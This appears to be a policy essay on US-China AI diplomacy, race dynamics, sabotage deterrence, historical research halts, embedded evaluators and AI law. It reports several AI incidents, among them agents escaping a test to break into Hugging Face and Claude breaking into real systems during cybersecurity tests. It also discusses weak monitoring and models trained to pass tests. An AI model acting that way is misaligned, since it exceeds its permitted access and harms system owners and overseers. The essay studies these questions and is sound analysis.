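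Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026, item 7). The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match almost word for word. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", and promised the next meeting "by" November rather than "in" November. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay by Gilad Abiri, still gave November as the date for the next round. Abiri wants the two countries to talk next about what developers must do before they release a system.

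*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to report. The channel would probably be most useful for accidents. If an American company's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese data center, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack. An early call could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore recommends that the two governments make a habit of talking before an emergency.

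Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would rule out a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself, while the second would allow almost any autonomous weapon once a person had approved the operation.

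Neither government has released a text of the agreement, so it is unclear which version Xi accepted, if he accepted either. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, but that phrase is much broader than either version. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

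| Understanding | Published by both governments? | What each side gives up | Could the other side notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Yes | Little at present | Probably not |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes | Officials' time | Yes, if a meeting doesn't happen |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | Some secrecy about accidents | Only if it learned of the accident another way |
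| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | No | Perhaps some autonomous weapons | Probably not |

None of these has yet visibly stopped either country from doing something it wanted to do. The incident channel comes closest, since it would eventually require someone to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. The halt to nuclear testing, by contrast, stopped generals and weapons scientists on both sides from carrying out tests they wanted.

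An unwritten understanding can still become a norm if the two governments keep repeating it. But Beijing has some reason for doubt, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop a similar limit from its contract. A Chinese planner might conclude that the US military wants such weapons, although the Pentagon denied wanting them.

### Who has signed the declarations on military AI

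Other countries have tried to set common rules at a series of summits on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a short call for responsible use. The United States issued its own, more detailed declaration the same month. The next two summits, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, each produced a longer list of principles.

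| Declaration | Countries that backed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | No | No |

None of the four is binding. Russia backed none of them. China backed only the first and vaguest, and by 2026 the United States had also stopped giving its support. As a result, none of the three largest nuclear powers supports the most recent principles.

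The wording on nuclear weapons shows how negotiators give up content to gain signatures. Under the first American draft in 2023, states would keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The version other countries joined that November left this out. The Seoul text restored it. China declined to endorse that text, but two months later Xi and Biden affirmed the same idea. China may have been willing to accept the limit in an agreement with an equal, but not to sign a document written by others.

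China has also asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal to a UN meeting defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly. The ban would cover only weapons that meet all five criteria: they are lethal, act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and can evolve by learning in ways people did not expect. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so this ban would barely restrict China.

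### Does "the other side won't stop" hold up?

People in both countries can argue that slowing down is pointless because the rival will carry on. In Washington, people who argue this often also believe that whoever first builds AI as capable as people will win for good. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, criticizes that belief. Anthropic takes a milder position in its scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead because the leader can shape the rules, and that America's main task is to avoid wasting its advantage in computing power.

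Chinese developers have not stopped, but their record is little evidence of whether they would. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts their best models several months or more behind the American ones and describes a shortage of computing power. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, saying in 2024 that "money has never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were. A developer in that position goes as fast as it can and has no lead to give up.

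There is some evidence of caution in China. Since 2023, the government has required many chatbots to pass a security assessment before companies offer them to the public, although the assessments largely concern political content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its latest model's training data and accepted a lower score. Brookings describes national programs that aim mainly to spread AI through factories, hospitals and schools, a different goal from racing to build the strongest model, though China's armed forces also want AI.

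Chinese officials say they want to cooperate. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue a few days after the Washington summit. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump rejected global rules on AI. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind gains more from a joint slowdown. But this evidence doesn't support the claim that China refuses to slow down, and Washington has never made Beijing a concrete, verifiable offer.

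Each government also gives the other reasons for suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese officials have long called such controls an attempt to contain China. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders hugged but did not resolve their dispute over chips.

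### How far a lead lets one side slow down

Dario Amodei makes a more limited version of the argument. He wants to slow down, but *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he thinks American companies can do so only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed down more than that, he fears, China could dominate democracies militarily. In his November essay, Amodei rejects a full pause for the same reason and wants coordination with China alongside strict controls on chip exports. Those controls help his plan by lengthening the American lead, but they also make China less likely to trust an American proposal.

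If the United States is six months ahead and halves its speed while China keeps its own pace, China catches up after 12 months. In that time, the United States does work that would have taken six months at full speed, so slowing down gives it six extra months, equal to its original lead.

The lead could last longer if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. *America First*, a Substack essay, argues that slowing the American frontier would probably slow open models elsewhere too, because their developers build on what the leaders reveal. It bases this on another writer's rough estimate. If 40% of China's speed comes from learning from American models, halving American speed would reduce China's by 20%, and the lead would last 20 months instead of 12. The delay would then be ten months. This figure is probably too high, because Chinese developers would respond by doing more of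 their own research.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop, but asks what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, drones or electricity, which a higher benchmark score does not provide. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. If control is that hard, a Chinese lead is dangerous mostly because China might lose control too, and Beijing has strong reasons to avoid that.

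A large American lead could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing thought American companies were about to succeed, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. The warning is speculation about what Chinese leaders would do, but the same fear appears in the race model as high enmity, which makes a competitor willing to take large risks to avoid losing.

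Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, accepts that the American lead limits what the United States can do alone. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate hard. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

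Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe. But even the delay Amodei hopes for may be longer than the United States can manage alone. In September, he wrote of gaining an extra year or two, while Brookings estimates that China is only several months or more behind. Unless the US lead is toward the long end of that estimate or grows, the delay would require Chinese cooperation.

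Smaller measures raise this problem much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would reduce America's roughly ten-to-one advantage in computing power by perhaps 1% or 2%. It adds that most people who want a full pause want it to apply to both countries. The estimate covers measures like testing, so someone can accept it and still think a long unilateral pause would give up the lead.

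The dialogue could help make a larger agreement possible. IFP, a think tank, suggests that the two governments use it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying a deal. In 1958, Eisenhower similarly waited for the scientists' report on what they could detect before he offered to stop American nuclear tests.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a way for states to restrain each other without trust. It argues that if one state came close to building AI far more capable than any human, its rivals would expect either domination or a disaster nobody could control. They would try to stop it, first by spying, then by secretly corrupting its training runs, and in the end perhaps by bombing its data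 centers. The paper concludes that no state will make an open bid for supremacy, because every state can foresee this response.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the major powers' position. They want states to make it more stable by stating what would provoke them and by building data centers far from cities.

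A simple inequality shows when the threat is believable. A rival gains from sabotage if

b · s · L > r

where b is the chance, in its view, that the project would otherwise succeed, s is the chance that sabotage works, L is what it would lose if the project succeeded, and r is the expected cost of retaliation. If L is 100, r is 20 and s is 0.5, the rival attacks once b passes 0.4. If the leader spreads its chips over many sites and s falls to 0.25, the rival waits until b reaches 0.8. Below an s of 0.2, it never attacks.

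The rival may learn of an advance too late to stop it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that deterrence requires warning signs that states can see early enough to act on. If AI speeds up AI research, b could jump from 0.2 to 0.9 within weeks without any visible change outside the data center. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, also questioned whether states could rely on sabotage. A strike can destroy chips, but the rival would still know how to train models more cheaply if it had found a way.

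The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction discourages states from using weapons they already have, whereas sabotage would have to stop a rival from building something, which states have seldom tried against a strong opponent. Kennedy's advisers considered joint action with the Soviet Union against China's nuclear program, but Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

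Defenders can answer that even a modest chance of losing a data center worth tens of billions of dollars might make a government more careful. That is plausible, but the same risk could equally make the government hide its work, which would leave the other side more nervous and less well informed.

A plan from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project would make the vulnerability part of an agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified deal in which the United States and China forbid rapid self-improvement by AI, publish what their largest training centers are doing, and let several countries stay at similar levels of AI development. If the deal broke down, they would destroy the computing power built under it, for instance with kill switches that each side holds for the other's machines. A state could then punish a breach without an airstrike,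 but it would have to let a rival hold a switch over its most valuable computers and publish the kind of information that Khrushchev refused to let inspectors see.

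## What has made informal restraint last

At least three times since 1974, biologists have agreed to stop work they thought dangerous, without a treaty or any means of sabotaging one another. Each halt began when some scientists asked the rest to stop. Two ended on terms their organizers accepted, and one researcher broke the third.

### Three halts in biology

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape the laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, the following February and replaced the halt with precautions that were stricter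 for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in June 1976.

Berg later said that scientists everywhere had respected the halt. Nobody can be sure, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret program to make weapons with the new genetics. A well-documented breach came later, in 1977, when a San Francisco laboratory that was racing others to clone the insulin gene broke the guidelines by using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones, and a journalist made the episode public months later.

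The second halt concerned bird flu research. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. They ended it a year later, but only for countries that had decided on safety conditions. The United States, which paid for much of the research, issued its funding rules the next month. In October 2014, it stopped funding some of this work for three years.

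The norm against creating babies from edited embryos had no end date. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to go ahead until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed, but they gave nobody the job of deciding when those conditions were met. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He Jiankui had cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which said trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. Several American scientists had known of the plan, and some had argued against it, but none warned the public.

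| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | Embryo editing, from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A small field, with 11 signatories | 39 signatories, with two teams at the center | Many gene-editing laboratories and fertility clinics |
| Commercial stakes | Small until 1976 | Almost none | Small at first, now growing |
| Visibility of breaches | High for published work, none for secret weapons work | High, since few laboratories could do it | Low until somebody announced a birth |
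| Sanctions | Disapproval, then loss of federal grants | Disapproval and loss of grants | Disapproval, dismissal and prison |
| What replaced the halt | NIH guidelines | National funding rules | Criminal law in China and bans elsewhere, but no common global rule |

The norm against creating gene-edited babies survived He Jiankui's breach of it. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and nobody else is known to have produced an edited child. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect a breach to do a norm little harm when everyone agrees that it was a breach. Commercial interest may be a harder test. In 2025, American startups began openly working toward edited babies, and one of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers who reportedly included Sam Altman.

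### How far the lessons carry over to AI

In the first two cases, the people whose restraint mattered were few and mostly knew one another. AI shares part of this advantage, because only a handful of companies have the enormous data centers needed to train a frontier model. He Jiankui, by contrast, needed little more than a laboratory and a cooperative clinic. But American and Chinese developers do not form one professional community, and a developer a few months behind can soon do what the leaders declined to do.

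The comparison is weakest on money. When Berg's letter appeared, there was almost no biotechnology industry. Genentech's founders started the company in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. A biologist who waited lost a few months in the race to be first, but rivals were waiting too. Investors value Anthropic and OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars, largely for models the companies have yet to build. The insulin episode suggests that careful habits weaken as the potential reward grows.

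Biologists also had to publish their experiments to win fame, so a scientist who broke the halt for fame, the usual motive, would have had to reveal the breach, as He Jiankui did. The Soviet weapons program needed no credit and stayed hidden until a defector described it in 1989. An AI developer has to reveal a model to sell it, but if it uses the model only to speed up its own research, it can benefit without telling anyone, as the weapons program did.

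Public agencies paid for most of the work on recombinant DNA and bird flu, and they could attach conditions to their grants without losing money. AI companies depend on investors, who gain when development goes ahead. The US government is a large customer and could set similar conditions, but in its dispute with Anthropic it used its buying power to remove a limit.

The two halts that ended well were narrow and had something to replace them. Berg's letter named particular experiments, and seven months later a meeting decided what came next. The flu researchers' halt ran past its planned 60 days, but governments used the time to write rules. The nuclear powers, by contrast, had not agreed on anything to replace their testing halt when it collapsed in 1961. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is similarly narrow. The company's postponed training run has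 a provisional date, but the company has not published a test that it must pass before starting the run.

Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. The hazards Berg feared mostly did not appear, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years, so nobody found out whether biologists would have kept obeying strict limits for decades. AI developers who use a pause for testing may find reasons to extend it, and their restraint would then be under more strain than the biologists' ever was.

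### What embedded evaluators can see and report

Developers can't easily change who funds them, but they can make breaches more visible by admitting embedded evaluators. In the September essay, Amodei wanted these evaluators to check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process and the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

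On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get this access. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

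OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, but only Anthropic appears to have announced that any are working on such terms. More companies have accepted lighter scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from agents that companies use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also lists Amazon as a past partner. Neither the pilot's participants nor METR's listed partners include xAI or a Chinese developer.

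Preparing for outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers look at anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

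### What METR's reviews show about self-reporting

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October, before METR's new access took effect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and much less because its safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

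A reader of the public report would therefore have reached the same verdict as METR, but for worse reasons. The reasons matter because safety that comes mostly from the models' limited capability shrinks with each stronger model, whereas good monitoring might have carried over.

The October review could judge Anthropic's argument but could not find facts that the company had left out or never noticed, some of which were important. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company belatedly discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological requests. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It did not do so, and it redacted nothing, but under such terms the public would never see a review that a company had blocked.

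METR (2026) had found similar weaknesses in May, when it reviewed the claim in Anthropic's previous Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

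By November, METR had much better access, but readers' access had not improved. Anthropic had written publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. This small difference matters because Anthropic's promises to delay depend partly on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

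Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since a rival that learns how to automate research may race harder. But because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

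In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. He notes that METR shares a building with some AI companies' employees and acknowledges strong social ties between its staff and theirs. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which address his complaint about vetoes but not the one about revocable authority. Anthropic could still end METR's access whenever it liked, with some embarrassment, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. However, METR's reviews have been less deferential than one would expect from his argument.

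The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape control. A company may also have trained its models to do well on the available tests. Evaluators can check a promise such as "we will not start this run before January" much more reliably than a claim that a model is safe. Having evaluators therefore strengthens norms about pausing more than norms about releasing only safe models.

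### What the law has made binding

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

| Voluntary practice | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a safety framework | Required, and public | Required, and public | Risk assessment required; regulators see the full documents |
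| Reporting on a model at release | Public summary | Public summary | Documentation for regulators |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Not required | Not required | Often expected under a voluntary code of practice |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Only if the company's own framework says so | Only if the company's own framework says so | Company must reduce the risk; regulators can restrict sales |
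| Slowing or pausing training | Not covered | Not covered | No general duty |

New York came closest to legally requiring developers to withhold dangerous models. The bill its legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules that go somewhat further than either state's law, including regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer.

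Once a law defines a duty, companies have a reason to do only what the definition covers. The EU's duty to report incidents depends on what counts as "serious", which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes as unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. Before the law existed, a company could not have defended its silence by saying that its lawyers saw no duty to report.

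A penalty can weaken a norm. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centers introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting now seemed to regard lateness as something they could buy. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be similarly cheap for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, which earns that much in about ten minutes. The EU can fine the same company $1.5 billion, or 3% of its revenue, which is too much to treat as a fee.

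There is already one sign of bare compliance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that it was the first developer to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Because SB 53 makes the published framework binding, a cautious lawyer will want few promises in it. The more ambitious ones can stay in a policy that the company can still change.

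But law has also supported some norms, including publishing system cards promptly. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, which makes it easier for them to enforce norms that the law leaves out. A company that must report an incident also loses less by being frank about it. On balance, these laws probably strengthen the norms about disclosure. They do little for the norms about waiting, and a company that has met every legal duty may find it easier to argue that it has no further obligations.

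### Proposals before Congress

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal law: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and powers to control the pace of frontier development. In December, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three main bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI.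 This Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may respond coolly.

Federal law could also undo some of what the states have made binding. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the fall, and Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. By late November he was arguing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly supports that position. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws.

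### Does a good example spread?

Amodei has long argued that restraint can spread without any law. In what he calls a race to the top, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition pushes others to copy it. His main evidence is that rivals become interested in a practice once recruits cite it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

By early 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before the Seoul pledge, so Anthropic's example may well have influenced them. The rest published theirs after promising governments at Seoul that they would. Anthropic had supplied a model to copy, based on an idea METR had already helped to develop. But for most of the 11, a government's request seems to have mattered more than a fear of losing recruits.

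Weaker standards can also spread by example. Anthropic adopted a broader escape clause in October 2024, and within about six months Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made some of their own promises depend on what rivals do. The companies may have reached this position independently, since they faced the same competition. But if Anthropic's example encouraged the others to adopt frameworks, it may have encouraged the exceptions too.

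Recruits probably influence the practices they can see and care about. An engineer choosing between two offers can compare published policies, but can't easily tell whether either company monitors its models well. Customers have a narrower interest. A bank wants a model that won't leak its data, but gains little if the developer delays a training run to protect the public. Companies can also benefit from publicity for visible gestures, as when Anthropic's app rose to the top of the download charts after the company defied the Pentagon. That attention can fade before anyone checks what followed.

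Critics object that a leading company's example also spurs its rivals to race, and Amodei concedes that such a company accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks the first doesn't justify the second, because even the best current practices are far from adequate. He adds that Amodei admits setting an example still works for a company that is not in front, though less well.

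The disagreement is over whether Anthropic's example reduces the risk of catastrophe more than the added competition increases it. Suppose other companies follow that example and adopt practices that cut the risk by a quarter. The strategy still lowers the overall risk if the extra competition raises it by less than a third, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. Amodei's view depends on good practices removing a large share of the risk. If they remove only 5%, as a pessimist might think, an increase of just over 5% from faster development cancels the gain. Nobody has measured either effect.

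The embedded evaluators support Amodei's view better than the frameworks do. Within three weeks of Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI had promised to follow and six companies had signed an accord calling for independent outside assessment. But an auditor hired to meet a deadline may see much less than METR does at Anthropic. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than delaying a model, and in the first days after Anthropic postponed its training run, no rival announced that it would do the same.
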